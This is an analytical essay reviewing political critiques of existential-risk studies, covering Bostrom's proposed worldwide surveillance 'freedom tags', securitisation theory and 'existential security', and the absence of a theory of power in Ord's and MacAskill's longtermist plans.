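To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to a central system. AI software interprets the wearer's actions and nearby objects. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" reviews the recording and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom writes in a note that he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of how such a system might be used.

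Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, though he does not estimate what the tags would cost. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system could save money at that price, because it would prevent ordinary crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. His calculation does not include what people would lose if their rulers abused the system.

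### What Bostrom recommends

Critics can point to the paper's summary of policy implications, which says that to cope with easily made weapons in general, civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The paper appeared in a policy journal, and Bostrom presented the idea in a TED talk, a podcast and a magazine essay. The technology website Futurism reported the talk under the heading "Big Brother" and wrote that, in his view, mass surveillance "will be necessary". Cremer and Kemp conclude from Bostrom's outreach that the argument was "not intended to be an innocuous thought experiment". Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call the hypothesis the "most dramatic indication to date" of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead.

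Defenders can point to the conclusion, where Bostrom says he has given "a pro tanto reason to support strengthening surveillance capabilities", meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says he offers "no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. He also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

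The defenders are right that Bostrom does not recommend building the panopticon now. His practical suggestions are much more modest: vetting the staff of certain laboratories, tracking dangerous materials, strengthening the treaty against biological weapons, and letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA-synthesis machines to anyone.

Bostrom says the argument should already make people more favourable to stronger surveillance than they would otherwise be. He argues against waiting for a black ball to appear, because the warning might last only hours or days and the system would take years to build. Governments could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and he thinks the protection might be worth some increase in the risk of tyranny.

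Bostrom recommends giving more weight to one side of a decision without saying what the decision should be. That is legitimate in philosophy but an awkward basis for policy advice. He says "almost nothing about the potential downsides" before he turns to policing, on the grounds that people already know them. He discusses them later, but at far less length than the case in favour.

### Who would run it

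Bostrom suggests some safeguards. Several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could use the system. Or software could send an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would see the identifiable version only if at least ten of the citizens voted to investigate. These measures might restrain a corrupt officer, but they would do less against a government that could rewrite the rules or choose which bodies counted as independent.

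Bostrom wants the system to be able to suppress activities that "a very large supermajority of the population" strongly opposes, and adds in brackets that "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" should oppose them too. On a plain reading, an activity that powerful groups supported would fall outside the system's purpose, however dangerous it was. He also says that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would be enough if one dominant superpower could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, and that the means need not be fully legitimate.

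Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) makes the political objection in the most detail. He argues that a world surveillance state would build the technologies that people most fear. It would need advanced AI to interpret the recordings and superior weapons to defeat rebels, and Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep a nuclear arsenal. It would also have reasons to look for new weapons and to suppress harmless inventions that made its rivals rich. The power to reduce risk would not give its rulers a motive to do so, and Tabarrok notes that present governments often subsidise pollution when they could tax it.

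Bostrom's own history of the atomic bomb supports this objection. The physicist Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned the American government about nuclear fission, and the government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. After the war many scientists wanted international control, but by then they had little say. In a note, Bostrom imagines leaders who would kill much of their own population to stay in power, using a centralised AI police force to crush resistance. He thinks automation would probably weaken their motive by making everyone rich. The note comes closer to a theory of the state than anything in his main argument, but he does not use it to judge who should control the tags.

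### Whether states are the greater danger

Tabarrok argues that states, not lone fanatics, have come closest to causing devastation on the scale Bostrom defines. He writes that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population and that the Soviet Union and communist China together probably killed over 100 million people. Such totals are uncertain. About a fifth of Cambodians died under the Khmer Rouge, but hunger and disease killed many of them, so Tabarrok is wrong to say that the regime executed nearly 20 per cent of the population.

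The general point does not depend on exact totals, since many of the worst mass killings in history required an army or a government. But that is partly because only armies and governments had the means. Bostrom asks what happens when small groups have them too, and we cannot learn that from a record that predates the change. The record is still a strong reason to doubt that concentrating power is safe.

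### Whether mass surveillance prevents attacks

Existing surveillance programmes have a mixed record. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American government watchdog, reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of domestic phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The board judged that a second programme, which targeted foreigners abroad, had helped to uncover plots. Neither programme used cameras, so these findings are weak evidence of how well the tags would work, but they suggest that collecting more data about everyone is not always better than watching particular suspects.

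The number of people monitored makes the task harder. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent wearer in 10,000 each day, officers would have to examine 800,000 false alarms a day among eight billion wearers. If each of the 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual made one attempt and the system stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight attempts would succeed. Civilisation would survive the destruction of eight cities, but it might not survive the release of eight pathogens that could each kill billions. Both error rates are invented, but they show why Bostrom asks for almost perfect reliability.

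There is further evidence that governments, including elected ones, misuse surveillance. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites a European Parliament committee that documented democratic governments using spyware against their own citizens. It also cites research that found people in several societies censored themselves as AI surveillance spread.

### How the sum depends on a political estimate

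An example with invented numbers shows what Bostrom's argument leaves open. Suppose a black ball has a 10 per cent chance of devastating civilisation this century, and the surveillance system would prevent 80 per cent of such disasters, lowering the chance by 8 percentage points. Suppose also that devastation counts as 100 units of harm and permanent tyranny as 1,000, because people might eventually recover from devastation but never from permanent tyranny. If so, the system averts an expected 0.08 × 100 = 8 units of harm from devastation.

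| Invented effect on the chance of permanent tyranny | Devastation averted | Change in harm from tyranny | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.5 percentage points | 8 | −5 | +13 |
| Rises by 0.5 percentage points | 8 | +5 | +3 |
| Rises by 2 percentage points | 8 | +20 | −12 |

The system would break even at a 0.8-percentage-point increase in the chance of permanent tyranny. The first row represents a possibility Bostrom himself raises, that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic. The last row represents Tabarrok's fears. Bostrom gives no estimate that would help a reader choose between them. An estimate would require some account of how rulers gain such powers, who can take the powers away, and how long a tyranny could last.

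Bostrom's low threshold for devastation also matters, because it includes many disasters that, unlike permanent tyranny, are not existential. If the black ball would instead cause extinction, and extinction also counted as 1,000 units, the harm averted would rise to 80, and the system could raise the chance of tyranny by up to 8 percentage points before it did more harm than good.

The other inputs are also open to dispute. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the argument, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is heading towards easy mass destruction and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, drops one at a time the assumptions that favour surveillance and concludes that, as things stand, surveillance is not a good idea. For example, an attacker could work in a country that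 refused to take part.

### Alternatives to the panopticon

Tabarrok would rather speed up invention. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could defeat a biological weapon without mass surveillance, and faster progress would shorten the wait between a dangerous invention and a defense against it. This assumes that every black ball has a defense that can arrive in time. Bostrom doubts that nuclear weapons have one. Faster progress would also bring dangerous inventions sooner.

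Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that protects liberty. He says Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet companies like Apple seem to have done less harm than he would have predicted in 2000. He wants to know why, and proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would guarantee specified freedoms while detecting catastrophic threats. Most existing systems have little outside oversight, so he sees plenty of room for improvement. He has not produced a design, and he says he is extremely uneasy about solutions that transfer power to people who build technology.

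*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, so that they can recognise black balls and leave them in the urn. Ćirković also wants governments to make reducing totalitarianism a priority, because he thinks it helps to create the apocalyptic residual. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, tighter control through surveillance could radicalise more people, and the larger threat would seem to justify still tighter control.

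A map of possible black balls would help attackers as well as defenders. The evidence for the link with totalitarianism is also weak, since Ćirković relies on a novel and on scholarship about totalitarian ideology, not on data about would-be mass killers. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that sought biological and nuclear weapons in the 1990s, arose in democratic Japan. Even in the novel, the astrophysicist's main ally is an American billionaire radicalised by ecological ideas. If halving the apocalyptic residual cuts the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, deradicalisation will mostly delay a catastrophe, as he partly concedes. The harm that tyrannies do to the people living under them is a much better reason to reduce totalitarianism.

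Ćirković nonetheless defends Bostrom against Hobson and Corry, saying that Bostrom's measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. That may be true of a system that governments build after a black ball has appeared, but not of one they build beforehand and keep on standby, because its controllers could misuse it even if the threat never came.

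## "Existential security": international relations scholars on protecting humanity as a whole

Hobson and Corry criticised Bostrom in a reply mainly to the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed that governments protect humankind from extinction as they now protect nations from attack. His proposal gave existential-risk studies an explicit theory of security, and Hobson and Corry asked what would follow from adopting it. Their exchange bears on the claim that the field favours remedies run by elites, while related work on why states cooperate or refuse to addresses the claim that the field has no theory of the state.

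### The limits of national defence

In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears says he thinks the "forces of destruction" have outgrown the "modes of protection", such as war and the balance of power, much as Marx thought that productive forces outgrow property relations. An army can stop tanks at a border but not the smoke from burning cities, which would dim the sun over the attacker's farms as well as the victim's. Building more weapons may make a country less safe, because its rivals will build more in response. Sears therefore argues that treating existential threats as matters of national security could make them worse. He also finds serious limitations in "human security", an approach from the 1990s that puts individuals first.

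Sears held some states more responsible than others. In a paper summarised in an online memorial, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he asked which of eight leading states had the means to threaten humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI. He concluded that only China, Russia and the United States did, and proposed reserving the term "great power" for such states.

### How a danger becomes a security issue

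Sears took his idea of security from securitisation theory. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace the theory to a 1989 paper by Ole Wæver, then a researcher in Copenhagen. Wæver borrowed the idea of a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, is part of getting married. A leader who calls something a threat to the nation's survival seems to describe a situation but, if people accept the claim, changes what the government may do.

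Suppose a health minister declares that an epidemic threatens the nation's survival and asks for power to close the borders without a vote. The minister is the "securitising actor", and the nation is the "referent object", the thing that needs protection. Parliament and the public are the audience. The attempt fails if they refuse, but if they agree, the issue leaves ordinary politics and the minister can act with fewer checks.

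None of these steps depends on how deadly the epidemic is. The theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat, and Wæver meant it partly as a warning. He wrote that "power holders" can always try to gain control of an issue by securitising it. He and his colleagues usually preferred "desecuritisation", which returns an issue to ordinary bargaining. Sears used a theory meant to make people wary of the word "security" to recommend a new kind of security. He was entitled to do so if the danger is real, but the theory gives reasons to be careful.

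### What Hobson and Corry object to

Hobson and Corry begin by arguing that the word "humanity" suggests one species facing one danger, when some people are far more exposed than others and some did far more to create the danger. In the past, people who claimed to speak for humanity or civilisation have also classed others as savages. Sears came to share some of this worry. Haydn Belfield's *Nathan Sears* (2023) quotes a message in which Sears called his own work "guilty of papering-over difference" and asked who defines humanity, and for what ends.

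His list of great powers shows that one can aim to protect humanity as a whole and still name the governments that endanger it. Unequal exposure is a harder problem, because a policy aimed only at the species' survival could neglect a famine that killed a hundred million people in poor countries.

Even survival is not a neutral goal. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, points out that nuclear-armed governments already use it to justify their arsenals. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's "very survival" was at stake. Supporters of deterrence and of disarmament both appeal to survival, so it cannot settle their dispute.

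Hobson and Corry then distinguish threats from risks. A threat, such as a missile in flight, is close and leads directly to harm. A risk lies in the conditions that make later harm possible, such as cheap machines for making DNA. An emergency over a missile ends when someone intercepts it or it lands, but the conditions for an engineered pandemic may last as long as people know enough biology, and many activities contribute to them. Emergency measures against risks could therefore spread widely and never end. Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance is their main example.

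Sears assumed that the logic of security stays the same whatever it protects. Hobson and Corry reply that Wæver modelled this logic on how states talked about national security from the 1940s onwards, which divided the world into "us" and "them". They fear that a planetary version would keep the habits of national security and implicitly depend on a world state to carry them out. Even the threat of an asteroid, which has no human allies, would not remove the division. Carl Sagan argued that without trusted global institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids would raise the risk of extinction, since whoever can push an asteroid away from Earth may be able to push one towards it. The historical argument is less convincing as a prediction, because if the language of security changed so much in the 1940s, it can change again, though Wæver thought it changes slowly.

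Hobson and Corry's remaining objection is that anyone who defined humanity's interest and chose how to protect it would gain the power to decide when normal rules cease to apply. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as whoever holds this power. Hobson and Corry expect a "global security elite" working within existing international hierarchies to take on that role.

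### Whether protecting humanity is dangerous in itself

Most of these objections show that existential security could be abused. Hobson and Corry mention violence committed in the name of humanity and civilisation, but they give no case of a government using the risk of extinction as a pretext. Police forces and quarantine laws can be abused too, but few people would abolish them for that reason.

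The objection about risks and threats is broader because it applies even to honest officials. If they treated a permanent condition as an emergency, they would have a reason to extend their powers every year. That would be dangerous in itself, but only where governments rely on emergency powers, and they can take precautions such as licensing laboratories and storing grain under ordinary law.

So far, governments have more often done too little. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) studied nuclear weapons and climate change and found that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats, meaning they treat them as permanent.

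In *Security and the Environment*, Floyd argues that whether securitisation is wrong depends on who benefits, and rejects the view that it is nearly always wrong. In the 1990s the Clinton administration described environmental damage as a security threat, but its policies did not match its language, and Floyd concludes that this mainly benefited the administration, not the American people. Under George W. Bush the environment lost its status as a security issue and almost vanished from the government's agenda. The Clinton years support Hobson and Corry's suspicion of people who invoke security, but the Bush years show that an issue may get less attention, rather than more open debate, once nobody calls it a security matter.

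Floyd later set out conditions for justified securitisation, modelled on just war theory. According to a *Symposium introduction* on that work, the threat must be objectively existential, and what is protected must meet basic human needs. The measures must also do less harm than they prevent and have a better chance of success than milder ones. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, she asks when emergency action becomes a duty and stresses that it must be a last resort.

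These conditions would exclude many abuses if someone impartial applied them. But a government that wants emergency powers will usually judge for itself whether it meets the conditions, so Hobson and Corry's question about who decides still needs an answer.

Hobson and Corry do not say what they would do instead, but end with questions for researchers, including how a divided and unequal world of states could come to value all lives. Nor do they explain how ordinary politics, which their argument might seem to favour, would persuade rival nuclear powers to disarm. They are not complete outsiders, since Hobson worked at the Cambridge centre where Sears had presented his paper online in May 2020. Belfield recalls that the paper led to a long debate there about the promise and dangers of securitisation. He still wants the great powers to take extraordinary action.

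### Working with states as they are

In 2022, *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations*, published by E-International Relations, described the two research communities as "fundamentally disjointed". One exception was Jenny Xiao's *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* (2021), which explained to effective altruists what the three main schools of international relations thought about cooperation. Xiao was a doctoral student in the field when she wrote it.

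Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. They expect a government considering an arms treaty to ask whether its rival will gain more from it or cheat. Liberal institutionalists reply that governments deal with one another repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later. Governments can also link issues, for example by threatening tariffs if a partner breaks an arms agreement. Constructivists argue that what counts as a national interest changes. Many nineteenth-century governments thought they needed colonies, and few would say so now.

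Xiao advises researchers to propose measures that reduce states' economic and military strength as little as possible, to work on international norms, and to encourage cooperation between companies, laboratories and scientists. The advice is practical, but it favours small remedies. She cites abolishing nuclear weapons as a policy that would be very hard to achieve, but it is also the policy that would remove the source of the danger.

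In a reply to a reader, she showed what political analysis can add to estimates of a disaster's toll. If a pandemic killed half of humanity and left buildings intact, most states would survive and might hoard food and fight over resources. If a catastrophe killed 99.99 per cent of people, hardly any states would remain to compete. She suggested, with much uncertainty, that the share of avoidable deaths from such rivalry might be highest in the mildest case.

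Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, asks why governments depend on weapons that could destroy them. He cites a war game about Taiwan that researchers ran 15 times, with three runs ending in a strategic nuclear exchange and hundreds of millions of casualties. He argues that if governments wanted survival above all, they would not accept this risk.

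His explanation is that they also want "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are. A long rivalry gives a country this sense through a familiar enemy and settled routines, even while it puts the country in physical danger. NATO, for instance, says that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to move to "common security", in which each treats its rivals' survival as a condition of its own. They would disarm but keep their sovereignty and high standing, which he thinks would make the change less threatening.

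A simpler explanation is that a government may hate relying on nuclear weapons but keep them because disarming would leave it vulnerable to rivals that kept theirs. To show that identity matters more, Lewis-Jones would need cases in which a state could have disarmed safely and refused. South Africa, which dismantled its bombs as apartheid was ending, does not help much because its identity and military situation were changing at the same time. His theory also treats each state as a single mind, so it does not explain which people or institutions within the state gain from keeping the weapons.

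### A forecast of world government

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler (2025) use the same three schools in defending the "time of perils" hypothesis, which predicts that the risk of extinction, unusually high now, will fall permanently if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Much of the case for longtermism depends on that fall in risk. If Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe applied to every century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years would be (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent, and the average wait for a catastrophe would be six centuries. Preventing a disaster today would still save billions of lives, but it would probably not secure a future of millions of years.

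Jebari and Adler argue that the risk will fall because some system of world governance will probably emerge, either as a single state or as a close union of states. They find support in each school:

- Some realists argue that nuclear weapons have made every state so vulnerable that all of them need a common authority. Daniel Deudney, for example, favours shared controls on weapons over a central world government.
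- The constructivist Alexander Wendt predicts a world state within about 200 years, because people and nations struggle for recognition as equals and only a world state could guarantee it.
- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy to reinforce one another until war between states becomes almost impossible.

Such a system would reduce the risk of great-power war and arms races and make it easier to cooperate against pandemics and climate change. But the agreement between the schools is weaker than it looks, because Jebari and Adler select the members of each who expect unity. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, does not expect it, because he argues that oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world and that powerful states use international institutions as tools. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by citing drones, satellites and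 cyberwarfare, but on institutions they say only that liberals disagree.

Jebari and Adler do not ask who would govern the world system or whether it could oppress people, the questions a critic of the field would most want them to discuss. If strong states control international institutions, such a system might keep the peace by making everyone else obey. Because Jebari and Adler measure only the risk of extinction, a permanent world tyranny that prevented nuclear war would count as a success, though it would be an existential catastrophe under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. They also argue that the system would be stable, but that is desirable only if the system is a good one.

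### Why great powers put themselves first

Sears came closer to an account of power in his doctoral dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action to protect humanity. He compared the 1940s attempt to bring atomic energy under international control, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and the debate about AI since 2014.

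He found that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree, because no world body can act for humanity without them. They can view the weapon as a threat to everyone, or they can view a rival who might get it first as the main threat. Which view prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, what leaders believe, and the influence and interests of the people at home who define the threat.

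Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The case suggests that agreement between great powers is not enough when none of them can check on the others.

Sears considered domestic interests, whereas Xiao, Lewis-Jones, and Jebari and Adler mostly discuss how states behave towards one another. His work is good evidence against the claim that the field ignores who creates the risks, but it only partly answers the claim that the field lacks a theory of the state. He explains why governments fail to act together against an existing danger, but a theory of the state would also have to explain why they created it.

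## Ord's and MacAskill's plans for humanity's future, read by political philosophers

While Sears studied why governments fail to act against dangers they already face, Toby Ord and William MacAskill have asked how humanity should choose its long-term future. Ord set out a "grand strategy" in *The Precipice*, and MacAskill proposed a looser plan in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, accepted many criticisms of Bostrom but argued that they do not apply to Ord's version. Political philosophers have since found different faults in both plans. These faults relate mainly to the claims that the field favours remedies run by elites and has no theory of the state.

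### Ord's three stages

Ord wants humanity to first reach "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. People would then work out what kind of future would be best, during a period called the Long Reflection. Humanity would try to achieve its potential only after that. Ord intends this order to stop people from making irreversible choices before they have thought them through.

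The two-stage plan also strengthens Cremer and Kemp's objection to protecting a potential that nobody has yet defined. Suppose that most people voted to give up advanced technology permanently. In the first stage, a guardian of humanity's potential might feel bound to stop them, but in the second stage, the reflection, their choice would be one of the futures under discussion. Cremer and Kemp conceded that extinction doesn't raise this problem, because it closes off nearly every option, including the reflection. For outcomes short of extinction, even sympathetic philosophers find it unclear which ones count as existential. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) avoid the term "existential risk" partly because they find it hard to separate such risks from other lasting changes for the worse.

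Ord could reply that the first stage should only keep options open, so that people may give up a technology but not bind their descendants. That resolves the example, but some options threaten others. Keeping open the option of building superintelligent machines, for instance, may leave a risk that they destroy everything else.

### Who would reflect, and who would rule

The political philosopher Alex McLaughlin attacks both plans in *Visionaries and Crackpots, Maniacs and Saints*. He has worked inside the field, and *Dr Alex McLaughlin*, a profile from the science-policy centre CSaP, lists him as a research associate at Kemp's institute in Cambridge.

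He begins by comparing longtermism with older work on justice between generations. He argues that longtermists offer a new account of why the future is valuable, which makes them especially concerned with events that would cut its value short. Schmidt and Barrett show that this difference matters because we may owe it to whoever comes after us not to ruin their lives, but it is harder to see how we could owe anyone the chance to exist.

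McLaughlin thinks the focus on existential risk is implausible and leads longtermists into unattractive political positions. He calls Ord's strategy antidemocratic and elitist, and he says MacAskill's experimentalism implies a crude libertarianism. He adds that longtermists often seem unaware of how strong these positions are, or how much they differ from their allies' positions.

*The Precipice* gives the charge of elitism some support. Ord expects moral philosophy to play a central part in the Long Reflection, with help from other disciplines, and he thinks many people alive at the time would take only a passing interest. He cares more about rigorous debate than about pleasing the people then living, because he wants its conclusions to last. A small, interested minority could therefore set the direction for everyone. But he does not propose to exclude anybody, and humanity would not have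 to wait for a complete answer, only to have enough confidence in the broad direction before each irreversible step.

Whether the plan is antidemocratic depends on why one values democracy. Schmidt and Barrett distinguish people who value it for its results from those who value it because it gives everyone an equal say. The first group could accept a debate led by philosophers if it produced better answers, but the second would still require a vote, however rigorous the debate. Ord compares the plan's first two stages to designing a constitution for humanity. He leaves the procedure open, so "antidemocratic" is too strong, but he describes no ratification or other step at which the people bound by the plan could reject it.

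Ord doesn't say who would decide that existential risk is low enough for the Long Reflection to begin. If a world agency had reduced the risk by controlling laboratories and weapons, and had to give up those powers once the danger passed, it would have a reason to report that the danger remained. Ord sees part of the problem, and warns that some forms of world government would raise existential risk by making global totalitarianism possible. But he doesn't say which institutions should hold power during the reflection or how people could remove their leaders.

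That omission matters more the longer the reflection lasts, and MacAskill thinks it could be worth spending many centuries on. Suppose the institutions protecting the debate had a 2 per cent chance each century of falling to someone who would shut it down. The chance within ten centuries would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10). The 2 per cent is invented, but anyone who defends the plan needs grounds for expecting the real figure to be low.

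McLaughlin complains more broadly that longtermists won't engage with political thought. He told the philosopher Richard Chappell, in the comments on Chappell's *The No Duty No Good Fallacy*, that ignoring power and democracy helps to make effective altruism "a fundamentally conservative movement". Chappell called the charge groundless and accused McLaughlin of repeating the complaints of public critics such as Torres without engaging with longtermists' reasons for disagreeing. Crary, like McLaughlin, thinks an uncritical attitude to existing institutions is built into longtermism.

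Their deeper disagreement is about method. Chappell thinks an abstract, impartial standpoint is the right one for judging public policy, whereas McLaughlin says the authority of this standpoint is what is in dispute. Chappell also said he is inclined to ignore certain academic literatures because he thinks their foundations are mistaken. That is a coherent reason not to read them, but it partly confirms McLaughlin's description.

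### MacAskill's political experimentalism

MacAskill doubts that a Long Reflection will ever happen and treats it as an ideal to approximate. He compares present society to molten glass, which can still take many shapes but may soon set. He fears that one set of values, quite possibly a mistaken one, will become practically permanent, so he wants to keep options open and let societies try different ways of living. He likens this "political experimentalism" to John Stuart Mill's case for individual liberty, as Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports. Wolfendale's *The Weight of Forever* lists its main elements as free speech, free migration and experiments such as charter cities, which have their own laws inside a host country. People could compare the results and move to the societies they preferred.

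A critic could understandably call this libertarian, since it resembles the minimal state that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in the 1970s, in which people could found, join and leave communities of almost any kind. The usual objection is that leaving takes money, a visa and a willingness to part from one's family, so the people a bad society harms most are often the least able to go. A city may also attract migrants with low taxes while its pollution harms its neighbours, so its growth would show that it appealed to people who could move but wouldn't show that its values were better.

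The word "crude" is unfair, though, because MacAskill allows for charter cities based on any political ideology, including Marxism. He also suggests that international rules might have to stop any single country from becoming dominant, much as competition law restrains companies. Nozick would have objected to an authority powerful enough to enforce such rules.

But an authority that could keep borders open and restrain the largest countries would be stronger than any existing international institution, and whoever captured it could impose the lock-in that MacAskill fears. He recognises a version of this problem in what he calls the lock-in paradox, where people may have to lock in some values and institutions now to prevent others from locking in worse ones later. He does not explain who would enforce the locked-in rules or what would restrain the enforcers.

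The two plans also differ in how people would discover what is good. Ord relies on argument, while MacAskill relies more on competition between societies, and a society can attract migrants even if its arguments persuade no one. This difference supports McLaughlin's remark that longtermists overlook how far their political positions diverge.

Wolfendale says MacAskill approaches politics "without a working theory of power", meaning an account of how people win power, fight it and resist its corrupting influence. He notes that MacAskill urges readers to shape all of future history but also to work for gradual change within the present system. "Conservative" is a fair description of that gradual approach, though an odd one for the ambition to shape all of history.

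### Empires, institutions and linked risks

MacAskill admires the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when rival philosophies flourished. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, points out that it is also known as the Warring States period, and he thinks the absence of an empire helped different values survive. Anyone who wants such diversity should therefore ask which institutions could prevent an empire without permanent war. Schliesser concedes that MacAskill mentions institutional design, but says it plays no role in his argument.

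He also accuses MacAskill and his movement of claiming the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. He notes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values came about through conquest. The accusation goes too far, because MacAskill is trying to persuade readers, who can ignore him. It would be fair if the movement could write its values into institutions that nobody else could change.

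In an earlier essay, *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, Schliesser (2022) argues that the neglect of institutions also distorts MacAskill's probability estimates. MacAskill thinks a breakdown in international cooperation or a long technological stagnation could stall the effort to end carbon emissions, and he puts the chance of each at about one in three. Schliesser objects that MacAskill treats linked risks as separate. A world war, for example, would both end cooperation and produce enormous emissions.

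If the two obstacles were independent, the chance of meeting at least one would be 1 − (2/3)^2, or about 56 per cent, and the chance of meeting both would be (1/3)^2, or about 11 per cent. If they always occurred together, each figure would be 33 per cent. A link this strong would make meeting at least one obstacle less likely, but it would triple the chance of meeting both.

For the same reason, Schliesser finds MacAskill's 1 per cent estimate for engineered pandemics too optimistic, given that MacAskill reports a 23 per cent chance of a third world war by 2050. That doesn't follow, because the 1 per cent may already allow for war. At a constant annual rate, the chance of such a war by 2100 would be about one half. If the pandemic risk were 0.5 per cent without a war and 1.5 per cent with one, the average would still be 1 per cent.

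But the average would obscure the useful fact that preventing the war would halve the risk from pandemics. MacAskill does say that great-power war increases other dangers. Schliesser's stronger objection is that MacAskill constantly refers to "international cooperation" and "the international system" but never explains what makes them hold or fail.

Schliesser also objects to how MacAskill treats justice. MacAskill writes that extreme warming would be a "colossal injustice" to poor tropical countries that did little to cause it, but he then returns to whether civilisation would collapse and does not discuss reparations. People harmed by past emissions have reason to ask who owes what for them, but someone who ranks policies by their effect on the whole future has little reason to ask.

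### An agenda for longtermist political philosophy

Some longtermists had noticed the gap themselves. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, a September 2022 working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, Barrett and Schmidt observed that almost no political philosophy engaged with longtermism. In the revised version, they propose "institutional longtermism", the view that people should often give significant weight to very long-term effects when they evaluate institutions.

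Schmidt and Barrett think the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. A donor may have only a tiny chance of affecting the distant future, whereas the American government had a budget of about $6 trillion in 2022. Institutions also tend to last. Schmidt and Barrett cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe a vicious cycle in which a group profits from an exploitative economy, gains political influence and uses it to keep the economy that way. This cycle is part of a theory of the state and gives a reason, missing from Ord's and MacAskill's plans, to expect powerful people to resist reform.

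Schmidt and Barrett also examine an argument that could justify overriding democracy altogether:

1. When enough value is at stake, consequences largely outweigh other considerations, such as justice and legitimacy.
2. Institutional choices that significantly affect the long-term future put an enormous amount of value at stake.
3. Consequences should therefore largely decide those choices.

Organisers of a Long Reflection who accepted this argument could ignore a hostile majority if they were sure enough of their conclusions. Schmidt and Barrett reply that few theorists think a government can make itself legitimate by doing enough good. They also warn longtermists against any government that declares a perpetual emergency, because such a government might entrench bad values or become totalitarian. They add that democracies seem to do better on several long-term measures, and cite one attempt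 to score governments on long-run goals, in which higher scores correlated strongly with democracy. The correlation does not show that democracy causes the higher scores, since richer countries are also more likely to be democratic.

Much of this defends democracy as a means to a good future. That part of the defence would fail if an autocracy produced better long-term results. The part that rests on legitimacy would then have to withstand the argument that the stakes are high enough to override it. Someone who values an equal say for its own sake will want a stronger defence.

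Schmidt and Barrett use the Condorcet jury theorem to consider whether experts or the whole public should decide. The theorem applies when people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each of three voters has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to 35.2 per cent. Including everyone therefore helps only if ordinary people do better than chance. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that even experts may know little more than the public about how to improve the distant future, which would strengthen the case for drawing on a diverse crowd. But voters who follow the same media don't judge independently, and it is uncertain whether "Which future is best?" has a correct answer.

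In their research agenda, Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge the gap in work on politics but do little to fill it, leaving several of the critics' main concerns for later research. They ask whether longtermism could become an ideology that justifies the status quo, whether its reliance on billionaires is undemocratic, and whether more centralised world government would reduce risk or increase the danger of tyranny.

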